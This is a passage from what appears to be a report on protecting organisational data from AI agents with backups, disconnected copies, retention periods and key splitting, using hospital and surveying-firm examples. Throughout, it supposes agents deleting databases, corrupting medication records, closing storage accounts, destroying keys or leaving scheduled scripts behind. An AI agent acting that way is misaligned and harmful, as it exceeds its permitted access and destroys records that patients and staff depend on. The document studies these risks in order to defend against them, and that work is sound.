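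The restored files are still at AWS, and downloading 200 terabytes takes 44 hours at 10 gigabits a second or more than 18 days at one gigabit a second. Tape is therefore likely to be quicker for a hospital that runs its own servers. The cloud archive is likely to be quicker if the hospital's servers are already at AWS.

Slow retrieval doesn't make an archive disconnected. Reading an archived file can take hours, but an agent with the right credential can delete it without retrieving it first. AWS's *Understanding S3 Glacier storage classes for long-term data storage* lists a minimum storage duration of 180 days for Deep Archive, but this is a billing rule and doesn't prevent earlier deletion.

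### How much work a weekly copy loses

If an agent deletes a database that is copied weekly, the organisation loses between almost nothing and seven days of work, depending on how long ago the last copy was made. If the deletion is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between copies, or three and a half days. A hospital group that changes 4,000 bookings a day would lose 14,000 changes on average and 28,000 at worst.

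The time it takes to make the copy adds to both figures, because last week's tape is the only safe one until staff eject the new one:

average loss = interval ÷ 2 + time to write and disconnect the copy

The second term is a few minutes for a small database but at least 35 hours for 200 terabytes, which raises the average loss to about five days and the worst case to eight and a half days.

Copying more often reduces the loss, but someone has to handle each copy. The next table assumes 20 minutes of staff time to load a tape, check it, eject it, update the custody log and put it away, not counting the time it takes to write the data to the tape.

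| Copy made by hand | Most work lost | Average loss | Staff time in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 days | 3.5 days | 17 hours |
| Daily | 24 hours | 12 hours | 122 hours |
| Hourly | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2,920 hours |

The hourly schedule is more work than one full-time person can do, and it needs someone on duty every night. Daily is probably the practical limit for most organisations. Restore tests take extra time, and so does covering for the person who normally changes the tape, since changes are most likely to be missed when that person is on holiday.

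An organisation can keep an hourly copy in locked online storage and a weekly copy on tape. It then loses a week's work only if something destroys both the live data and the online copy.

### Mistakes that go unnoticed for two months

A recent copy is no use if the records were already damaged when it was made. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming and music notation. Even the best models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were severe but sparse, so they are easy to miss in a quick check. The jobs were simulations, and newer models may do better.

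Suppose that on 1 March the hospital group sets an agent to tidy its medication lists, and each day the agent gets the dose wrong in a few records. A pharmacist notices on 30 April, 60 days later. If the group keeps daily backups for 30 days, the oldest one dates from 31 March and already contains a month of wrong doses. For the patients whose records the agent changed in March, no backup holds the right dose.

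The group can work out how long it should have kept its copies:

retention ≥ time to notice + time to stop old copies expiring + interval between copies

The interval between copies affects how long each one must be kept, because the last clean copy may have been made almost a full interval before the first error. If it takes 60 days to notice the error and three days to stop the deletion of old copies, a weekly tape must be kept for 70 days, which means ten tapes in rotation. An organisation can't know in advance how long noticing will take, so it has to guess from how often people look at the data. Staff see tomorrow's bookings every day, but might not open a discharged patient's medication list for a year.

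Restoring the whole database to February would throw away two months of correct work by everyone else. Staff would do better to restore the old copy on a separate machine and use it to repair only the records the agent changed. They need a log of the agent's edits that also goes back 60 days to identify those records. If the agent was working under a nurse's login, staff won't be able to tell its edits from the nurse's in the log.

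Keeping every daily copy for a year means storing 365 of them. The NCSC's example of daily copies for a month and monthly ones for a year needs only about 42, but the older copies are a month apart. If the wrong doses had started on 28 March, the last clean copy still available in May might be the one from 1 March, and correct changes from the four weeks in between would exist only in the live data. Even 12 monthly copies of 200 terabytes would fill 80 tape cartridges of 30 terabytes each.

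### Copies that fail when someone needs them

Carnegie Endowment (2022) cites a 2021 survey by Veeam, a backup company, for the claim that 58 percent of noncloud backups fail. This is weak evidence of how often people lose data for good, because a backup job that fails overnight and succeeds the next morning might count as a failure. Veeam also has a commercial interest in reporting a high failure rate, since it sells backup products.

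Google's 2012 music recovery, in which about one tape in 314 was bad, is a better guide. If the hospital group's tapes were equally reliable, there would be a 2.5 percent chance that at least one of the eight cartridges needed for a restore was bad. With a second full set, the chance that both copies of at least one cartridge were bad would fall to about 0.008 percent. This assumes that the sets fail independently, so they should be stored in different places. Google had specialists looking after its tapes, so I expect a neglected office archive to do worse.

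A tape in perfect condition still needs a drive that can read it. LTO-10 drives can't read tapes from any earlier generation. If the group's LTO-9 drives break and it replaces them with LTO-10 drives, it can't read the old archive until it finds an older drive. The LTO Program says several suppliers still sell LTO-7, LTO-8 and LTO-9 equipment, but expects LTO-7 to be the first to become unavailable. The Program hasn't decided whether LTO-11 drives will read LTO-10 tapes. An organisation that means to keep scans for 25 years should therefore budget for copying them to new tapes several times.

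A second set of tapes doesn't help if staff lose the encryption key. Restore tests can miss this problem if they run on the usual backup server, which still has the key in its settings. The test should start on an empty machine, with the copy of the key that staff would have after a disaster.

### Paying for the second copy

Comparing tape with a cloud archive by price per terabyte misleads small organisations, because tape is expensive to set up but cheap to expand, while a cloud archive costs almost nothing to set up but charges monthly for each terabyte.

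Whether tape or a cloud archive is cheaper depends on how much data is stored. Suppose, using invented prices, that tape drives and a server cost $25,000, staff time costs $4,000 a year, and tape costs $10 a terabyte for each of two copies, while the cloud archive charges $2 a terabyte a month. Over five years, the hospital group would pay $49,000 to keep 200 terabytes on tape and $24,000 to keep them in the cloud. For 2,000 terabytes, tape would cost $85,000 and the cloud $240,000. At these prices, tape is cheaper above 450 terabytes. An organisation with only a few terabytes can avoid both by buying two external hard drives, which plug into any computer.

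Cloud bills also depend on the number of files. AWS adds 40 kilobytes of descriptive data to each file in Deep Archive and charges for it, so 50 million small files would add two terabytes of billed storage. Packing small files into larger ones before upload avoids most of this extra data and speeds up restore requests.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government lost G-Drive, a very large file store where civil servants had kept their working files since 2017, because it had no second copy. On 26 September 2025, workers at the National Information Resources Service, a state data centre in Daejeon, were moving lithium-ion batteries out of the server room that held G-Drive when one caught fire. The room burned, and all 709 government systems at the centre went down.

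The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* put the loss at 858 terabytes and the number of users at 125,000. The same newspaper's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) gave a higher figure of about 191,000 civil servants at 74 agencies, which may include people who had an account but didn't use the drive.

In the first week after the fire, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety said that G-Drive was hard to back up externally because it ran on "large-capacity, low-performance storage". A year later, state auditors reported that the centre had left G-Drive and the fire agency's big-data files out of its backups because they were unstructured and large, according to 김 (2026) in the Herald Business article *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*. The auditors confirmed that both were permanently lost.

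Neither explanation mentions money. *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025), a Financial News editorial published three days after the fire, blamed the budget, but for the delay to the government's backup arrangements in general.

Backing up G-Drive would have been slow but feasible. Its 858 terabytes would fit on 29 of today's 30 TB cartridges, and four current drives could write them in about six days. If G-Drive's slow storage could supply only 400 megabytes a second, the first copy would have taken 25 days, but later backups could have copied only the changes. The Asia Business Daily's *101 Administrative Systems Restored* reports that the centre backed up most of its other data offline at the end of each month. Doing the same for G-Drive would have saved everything except September's work.

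The centre had in effect classified G-Drive by file type and volume rather than by the consequences of losing it, which varied a good deal. Approved documents and official reports also went into a separate system, Onnara, so the ministry believes the final versions survive. But the Ministry of Personnel Management had kept all its work files on G-Drive and presumably lost most of its drafts, notes and working data.

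Having a backup didn't always help the other systems. The auditors found that 237 of the 709 kept the original and the backup in the same server room. Carnegie Endowment reports that many customers of the hosting company OVH had similarly kept both in one data centre before an earlier fire. Restoring all 709 systems took 95 days. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the centre had set no target recovery times and began with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

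The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the centre's first estimate of 59.7 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Indirect costs account for 249.4 billion won of the total, including the lost files, civil servants' lost productivity and the public's wasted time. 김 gives no separate figure for G-Drive.

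The government now plans to match each system's protection to how long the public can do without it. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the national committee on AI strategy, proposes four grades:

| Grade | Example | Longest wait | Most work lost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | 1 hour | Almost none | Two centres running at once |
| A2 | Epidemic control | 3–12 hours | A few minutes | A second system on standby |
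| A3 | Budgets and accounts | 1–5 days | A few minutes | A live copy of the data, restored to other servers |
| A4 | Agency websites | No target | No target | Backups stored at another site |

Faster recovery is expensive. For 2026 the plan sets aside 212 billion won to run 13 systems in two centres at once, or about 16.3 billion won each. Copying the data of 121 others costs 94 billion won, or about 0.8 billion won each. The 13 may be larger systems, so the comparison may overstate the added cost of faster recovery. The national health insurer told the committee that it allows four weeks or more to recover from offsite backups, compared with three hours from a site that is ready to take over.

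All three faster methods rely on replicas, so none of them protects against a deletion by an agent.

### Backups and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases. For example, the right applies when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping it.

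An organisation can refuse an erasure request if the law requires it to keep the data, if it needs the data for legal claims, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific research. The hospital group could probably refuse to erase trial scans on one of these grounds, but it would struggle to refuse someone who wants to leave its fundraising list.

Deleting that person from the live list takes a minute. To delete them from an offline backup, staff would have to fetch every tape, copy it without that entry, and destroy the original. Each request would expose the whole archive to the mistakes that disconnection is meant to prevent. If the backup had a compliance lock, staff couldn't delete the entry until the lock expired.

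The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) calls backups an important protection against incidents such as ransomware and says that changing them to erase personal data may not be advisable, depending on the technology and the risks. An organisation that leaves its backups unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The document draws on an investigation in which 764 organisations responded to 32 data protection authorities.

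The hospital group could do this in four steps:

1. Staff delete the person from the live system and add the record's number and the date to an erasure list.
2. The old backups expire on their normal schedule.
3. If staff restore a backup, they apply the list before anyone else can use the data.
4. They check that the entries are gone and keep proof.

The erasure list needs its own protection. It has to be newer than the backup, or the restore will bring back everyone who asked for erasure after the backup was made. If an agent destroys both the database and the list, the group can restore the data but can't lawfully resume using all of it. A copy of the list should therefore leave the building more often than the tapes do, which is easy because the list is short. It should hold record numbers instead of names, since a list of people who asked for erasure is itself sensitive.

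No retention period for erased data in backups is certain to be lawful yet. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about how organisations delete data from backups. Many organisations waited for the backups to expire automatically, which took a month in some cases and much longer in others. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

This conflicts with the need to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice damage. The 70 days in the medication example seem fairly easy to defend, because the group can explain what each part of the period is for. A ten-year lock on the fundraising list would be very hard to defend. The group should therefore store data with different retention periods separately, with short locks for most personal data and long ones only for records it has a duty or a good reason to keep. The EDPB criticises an organisation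 that applied the longest retention period for any of its data to all of it. A single locked vault for all the data makes the same mistake, and the lock prevents anyone from correcting it.

### Destroying the key instead

In the scheme described for Google's tapes, each user's data has its own key. This seems to resolve the conflict between erasing a person's data and leaving the backups untouched, since staff can destroy that person's key instead.

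Destroying an encryption key to erase one person's records works only if the organisation gave each person a separate key from the start. If everyone's records on a tape share one key, destroying it makes them all unreadable. Some records also belong to more than one person. If a letter discusses a mother and her baby, destroying the mother's key might also erase part of the baby's history.

Every copy of the key must also be destroyed. The EDPB found that some organisations masked or pseudonymised data instead of deleting it, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements. Encrypted data is open to a similar objection while any copy of the key survives. Even after every copy is destroyed, someone may one day break the encryption on a stolen tape.

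The main drawback for an organisation worried about agents is that a key store makes offline data deletable again. An agent with permission to destroy keys could make every patient's record unreadable, including copies on tapes it could never reach. The hospital group can guard against this by keeping an offline copy of the keys for as long as it would take to notice the damage. But then a person's data isn't fully erased until that copy expires, so the group still has to justify a delay to a regulator.

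## Which records justify physical disconnection

A disconnected copy is slow to restore and out of date by the time staff restore it, so an organisation should disconnect only the records that justify these drawbacks. Banking regulators and the operators of root signing keys have already chosen which records to isolate in their own fields, but their choices and reasons differ, and not all of them require physical separation.

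### What banks have to separate

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets security rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under Article 12, each firm decides what to back up and how often according to how critical or confidential the data is. When a firm restores a backup on its own systems, those systems must be "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system".

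That requirement applies to the systems a firm uses to restore data, and Article 12 doesn't say that stored copies must be offline. *DORA038*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, to a question about the requirement, describes these systems as "not directly connected with the main one". A bank could apparently comply while keeping every backup online. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, must be able to recover all transactions at the time of the disruption, so a nightly tape alone would break the rules for them.

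Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, told banks in *Secure Tertiary Data Backup* (2021) to "critically assess the need" for a third copy of their data, separate from both the live data and the ordinary backups. It required the larger banks to report their conclusions but did not require any bank to build a third copy. The HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) warned that new AI models could make attacks faster and more frequent, and told banks without a third copy to "revisit the decision".

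*Data Vaulting* (2022), by ASIFMA, a trade association of financial firms in Asia, reports that regulators expect data vaults to be "physically and logically isolated (air-gapped)", but that Hong Kong's guideline doesn't prescribe a particular solution. AWS offers to host the third copy of the data in its cloud, so at least one provider thinks logical separation can satisfy the guideline.

Sheltered Harbor, a voluntary US standard, came out of exercises that the Treasury ran after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. According to *Sheltered Harbor* (Lawrence, 2021), the exercises showed that banks had no good way to survive losing all their systems and their backups at once. Members now copy customer account data to a vault every night. By 2021, members held nearly three quarters of US deposits and brokerage accounts.

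The full Sheltered Harbor specification is available only to members and auditors. The public wording, in the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*, describes the vault as "completely separated from the institution’s infrastructure, including all backups". Lawrence took this to mean an offline vault and thought that public clouds did not isolate data fully. AWS has since published a design that it says meets the standard through "logical air-gapping". Software grants access to the vault at set times and then withdraws it, so the design does not count as an air gap under Shirey's definition.

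The standard covers few records. Account balances let customers reach their money while the bank rebuilds everything else, possibly on another firm's systems. The standard accepts a copy from the previous day's close, which Lawrence concedes is too old for many banking operations. *Sheltered Harbor*, from the community bank association ICBA, says members now also vault "other vital data sets".

ASIFMA's members doubt that vaults are worthwhile. They say every refresh reconnects the vault and gives malware a chance to enter, and they prefer undeletable online storage. They also called Sheltered Harbor's approach untested. Banks would have to pay for the vaults, so their association has a reason to find fault, but its advice on choosing data is sound. Configuration data, which records how systems are set up, suits a vault because it seldom changes, while transactions change too fast.

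### Why root keys stay in safes

Under version 1.4 of the CA/Browser Forum's requirements, from 2020, certificate authorities had to keep the systems that hold their root keys "in an offline state or air-gapped from all other networks". The current version requires "physically separate networks from all other CA Infrastructure" and at least two people for physical access. It defines "Air-Gapped" but doesn't require it, and its list of infrastructure includes root systems that are "Air-Gapped and otherwise".

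ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, goes further to protect the key at the top of that system. Software around the world uses the key to detect forged address data. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how staff keep the signing hardware in locked safes inside locked rooms and take it out only for scheduled ceremonies. The laptop they use starts from a read-only DVD, so a program can't leave anything in its operating system for the next ceremony.

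ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles to reach and use the root zone key. Couriers carry encrypted backups between sites. Seven outsiders in different places each hold a share of the key that decrypts those backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key.

ICANN could replace the root key if it lost every copy. Staff would discover the loss by the next ceremony, when they would still have at least 33 days of signatures. ICANN plans to publish a new key within 48 hours and then give at least 30 days' notice, which just fits within that time. A stolen key is more dangerous because a thief could use it before anyone noticed, so the safes, unlike the banks' vaults, protect mainly against misuse rather than loss.

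RAND, a research organisation, applies similar reasoning to model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. At the highest level, the report calls for completely isolated networks to prevent theft.

| Rule | Records | Operative words | Separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 12 | Financial firms' data | "physically and logically segregated" | Both, but only for the systems used in a restore |
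| Hong Kong | Banks' critical data | "critically assess the need" | None; banks must consider a third copy |
| Sheltered Harbor | Customer account data | "completely separated" | Unclear in public; AWS says logical is enough |
| CA/Browser Forum | Certificate authorities' root keys | "physically separate networks" | Physical |
| ICANN | Root key of the domain name system | "at least seven trusted persons from four different roles" | Physical, in safes between ceremonies |

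Both operators that insist on physical separation protect something small that they seldom use. Banks need their data all day, and their regulators are more willing to allow online copies.

### A rule for loss

For loss, an organisation can compare what disconnection saves with what it costs. A disconnected copy is worth having if

(chance of total loss without it − chance with it) × harm > yearly cost

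Both chances are per year. Removing a 0.2 percent chance of a $50 million loss, for example, is worth $100,000 a year.

If someone could rebuild the record, the harm from losing it is the cost of rebuilding it plus the disruption in the meantime. The yearly cost of keeping a disconnected copy includes staff time, restore tests and protecting the extra copy against theft.

The result depends heavily on which copies already exist. In the earlier example, adding a rarely tested tape to three copies that shared one credential cut the annual chance of total loss from 0.5 to 0.05 percent. If losing the data would cost $50 million, the tape is worth $225,000 a year.

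If the organisation already has a locked online copy, the chance of total loss is 0.024 percent. Adding the same tape lowers it to 0.0024 percent. That is still a tenfold reduction, but it removes only 0.0216 percentage points and is worth $10,800 a year. Keeping 200 terabytes on tape costs about $9,800 a year at the prices assumed earlier, so the net benefit is only about $1,000 a year.

At those prices, a loss would have to cost at least $45 million to justify adding tape to a locked online copy. The threshold is much lower for finished records because nobody has to refresh them. If two hard drives and a yearly check cost $500 a year, they are justified when a loss would cost more than about $2.3 million.

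### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows how likely an agent is to delete an organisation's records. The published reports of agents deleting data include no failure rate, and most organisations can't estimate one from their own history because they have never lost everything. In its 2026 letter, the HKMA told banks that the risk had changed but did not quantify it.

ICANN does publish a number. It chose its combinations of people so that the chance of a dishonest group being able to act together is below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. The result is very sensitive to that assumption. If *d* is the share who are dishonest, the chance that at least five of the seven outside key holders are is

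21*d*⁵(1 − *d*)² + 7*d*⁶(1 − *d*) + *d*⁷

At 5 percent this comes to about 6 in a million, and it is lower still because a thief would also need help from other people. At 10 percent it is about 176 in a million, or 29 times as high. The formula assumes that the holders turn dishonest independently, which is doubtful if somebody is bribing them.

An organisation can avoid some of this difficulty by working backwards. It divides the yearly cost of disconnection by the harm from a loss to find the smallest reduction in yearly risk that would justify the expense. If two drives cost $500 a year and the loss would be $50 million, the drives need to reduce the yearly chance of loss by only 0.001 percentage points, or one loss in 100,000 years. People who disagree about the true reduction may still agree that it's higher than that. When the threshold falls in the middle of their guesses, as it does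 for the 200 terabytes on tape, this method can't settle whether to disconnect.

The rule also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to a modest yearly bill, which is reasonable for a government that can absorb the loss. But Code Spaces closed after losing most of its data and backups, and a company facing that risk should be willing to pay more than the rule suggests, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their average claim.

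Some losses cannot be priced, such as the death of a patient whose allergy record is gone. The veterans whose files burned in St. Louis lost proof of their service, a harm that would not have appeared in the records centre's budget. For such records, managers can instead set the highest chance of loss they are willing to accept and look for the cheapest arrangement that meets it. They should also count harm to people outside the organisation. This harm is a good reason for regulators to be involved, since a bank weighing only its own losses would spend too little on preventing a panic among other banks' customers.

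### Tests for exposure

The rule for loss doesn't apply to leaks, since an extra copy can't prevent a leak. Three questions help decide whether to remove a record's readable copies from an agent's reach.

Whether a record justifies physical disconnection depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm from a leak. A bank can cancel a leaked card number and issue another within days, but a patient can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. A leaked cryptographic key falls in between, because its owner can replace it but can't take back what a thief has already read or signed with it.

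Whether to physically disconnect a record depends partly on how often people need it. ICANN can keep its signing hardware in a safe because it uses the hardware only at ceremonies. Staff on a hospital ward would soon leave the safe open if they had to unlock it for every prescription.

The decision to disconnect a record depends partly on whether a less revealing extract would serve the agent. An agent that reminds patients about appointments needs a time, a place and a telephone number, but not the reason for the visit. Sometimes the agent needs only a result. For example, ICANN's hardware signs data and gives users the signature without ever releasing the key in readable form.

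A record should have no readable online copy if people seldom need it and a leak would do permanent harm. Keeping it offline increases the risk of loss, so the organisation needs at least two offline copies. If staff need the record every day, it has to stay online, and the agent should get only an extract. Where an extract wouldn't work, as when an agent has to summarise a patient's full history, the hospital can open one patient's record at a time and close it when the job is done. People should do the tasks that an agent can't do even with this restricted access.

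### Where the six hospital datasets belong

The hospital group can now assign its datasets to storage. In the table, "locked copy" means a copy under a compliance lock in a separate account.

| Dataset | Online working copy | Locked online copy | Disconnected copy | What an agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment bookings | Yes | Hourly | None needed | Times, clinic codes and record numbers |
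| Patient histories | Yes | Hourly | Weekly tape, with some sets kept for years | One patient's notes at a time |
| Original trial scans | Yes, read-only | One | Two, at different sites | Permission to read |
| Source code | Yes | Daily | None needed | The code, without passwords |
| Payroll | Yes | After each pay run | None needed | Hours and staff numbers |
| Backup decryption key | No | No | Shares in three places | Nothing |

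The bookings change too quickly for a weekly tape to be much use, and staff could rebuild many of them, so an hourly locked copy is enough. Clinic codes reduce exposure because the agent can move an appointment without being shown that it is at a fertility clinic.

Patient histories need both a locked copy and a tape. Doctors use the working copy, and the locked copy is for restoring records after an ordinary accident. The tape is for events that destroy both of those copies, such as someone closing the accounts or the provider making a mistake. Even a tape about a week old would save years of notes that nobody outside the group has. Losing those notes could plausibly cost more than $45 million, the loss at which tape becomes worth its cost, even without counting deaths.

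The trial scans have the strongest case for disconnection. Disconnecting them is cheap because nobody adds to them, so the copies need only a yearly check. If losing the scans would cost $5 million, adding two disconnected copies to the locked copy would be worth about $1,080 a year. The working copy can stay online because study codes have replaced the names and an agent can't damage a read-only file. If the group expected someone to match the codes to patients, it should take the working copy offline too.

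A dozen developers have the source code on their laptops, so a tape copy would add almost no protection. Staff should remove any passwords from the code before giving it to an agent, since a password might give the agent access to a more valuable dataset.

Payroll would take weeks to rebuild. If rebuilding it cost $200,000, a disconnected copy would be worth $43 a year. But the group already sends tapes to the vault every week, so adding one small file costs almost nothing. It could reasonably add payroll if the data can lawfully stay on the tapes for as long as the patient histories do. Otherwise payroll should go on separate tapes or stay in locked storage.

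### Keeping the key away from the data

The backup key fails every exposure test, so it belongs offline. A leak could expose every patient's data, people need the key only for a restore, and an extract of it would be useless.

Backups run every hour, however, so the backup server needs a key to encrypt them. With public-key encryption, the server holds a public key that can only encrypt, and the private key that decrypts stays in the safe. An agent that steals the public key can't use it to read the backups. Checking an encrypted backup requires the private key, so staff should do that on an isolated machine. If the group's software uses the same key for encrypting and decrypting, that key has to be on the backup server, so no agent should run there or be able to log in to it.

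The private key also has to be stored apart from the tapes. If both are in one vault, a burglar who finds them can read everything, and a fire there destroys both. ICANN follows the same principle by keeping its signing hardware in one kind of safe and the credentials that activate it in another, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

Copying the key to several places protects it against loss but gives thieves more chances to steal it. Splitting it reduces both risks. In the simplest version of a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, software draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at a height equal to the key. Three people each receive one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis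 at any height.

Suppose that over ten years each hiding place has a 5 percent chance of losing what it holds and a 5 percent chance of a theft:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three shares, any two of which rebuild it | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The three shares suit a hospital group well because a thief would still need a tape. In every full restore test, staff should rebuild the key from a different pair of shares, so that they find a damaged share while the other two still work.

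### A small firm with one disk

A hypothetical land surveying firm has five employees and three terabytes of data. An agent on the owner's computer files drawings and drafts quotes. Clients have the finished drawings, but only the firm has the original measurements, including some of riverbanks and buildings that no longer exist. The owner thinks losing the measurements would cost $300,000. The live files and the firm's ordinary cloud backups share one login, and the firm can afford only one disconnected disk.

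The owner could also rent locked online storage. The next table uses the earlier chances of total loss and assumed yearly costs of $150 for the disk, including a few hours' work, and $120 for the online storage.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Chance of losing everything | Average yearly loss | Cost plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 0.5% | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Disk | $150 | 0.05% | $150 | $300 |
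| Locked store | $120 | 0.024% | $72 | $192 |
| Both | $270 | 0.0024% | $7 | $277 |

Either the store or the disk alone is far better than neither. By the rule, the firm should rent the store but not add the disk, which would cost $150 and save only $65.

The owner might still want the disk. Losing the measurements could close the firm, and having both the disk and the store costs on average only $85 a year more than having the store alone. The figures for the store also assume that it is properly separated from the agent. If the owner's laptop is signed in to the store's account, an agent could close the account by mistake. If this made the locked copy fail in one accident out of five instead of one in a hundred, the disk would save $270 a year, and the rule would favour it.

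James L says an organisation should never connect all its backups at once. A single disk can't meet this rule, because plugging it in exposes the firm's only offline copy. Backup guidance from communitiesuk lets an organisation meet the rule with either a removable device or an immutable location. If the firm also keeps a copy in an immutable location, the agent can't destroy that copy while the disk is connected.

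The measurements from finished jobs should go on the disk first. They are irreplaceable and don't change, so the owner needs to connect the disk only two or three times a year. Current jobs belong in the locked store, which can take a new copy every night. Maps that the firm downloaded from the government can stay off the disk if space runs out. If the owner encrypts the disk, they should keep the password on paper somewhere else.

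Before plugging the disk in, the owner should close the agent and disconnect the computer from the network. *IT Backup*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, similarly recommends keeping obsolete backup equipment offline and reconnecting it only from an isolated network. Closing the agent isn't enough if it has left a scheduled script behind, so a spare laptop that the agent has never used would be safer.

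The owner should save each batch of measurements in a new folder and never overwrite an old one, because with a single disk there is no earlier copy to restore. The owner should then take the disk home or put it in a bank deposit box, since a fire at the office would otherwise destroy it along with the computers.
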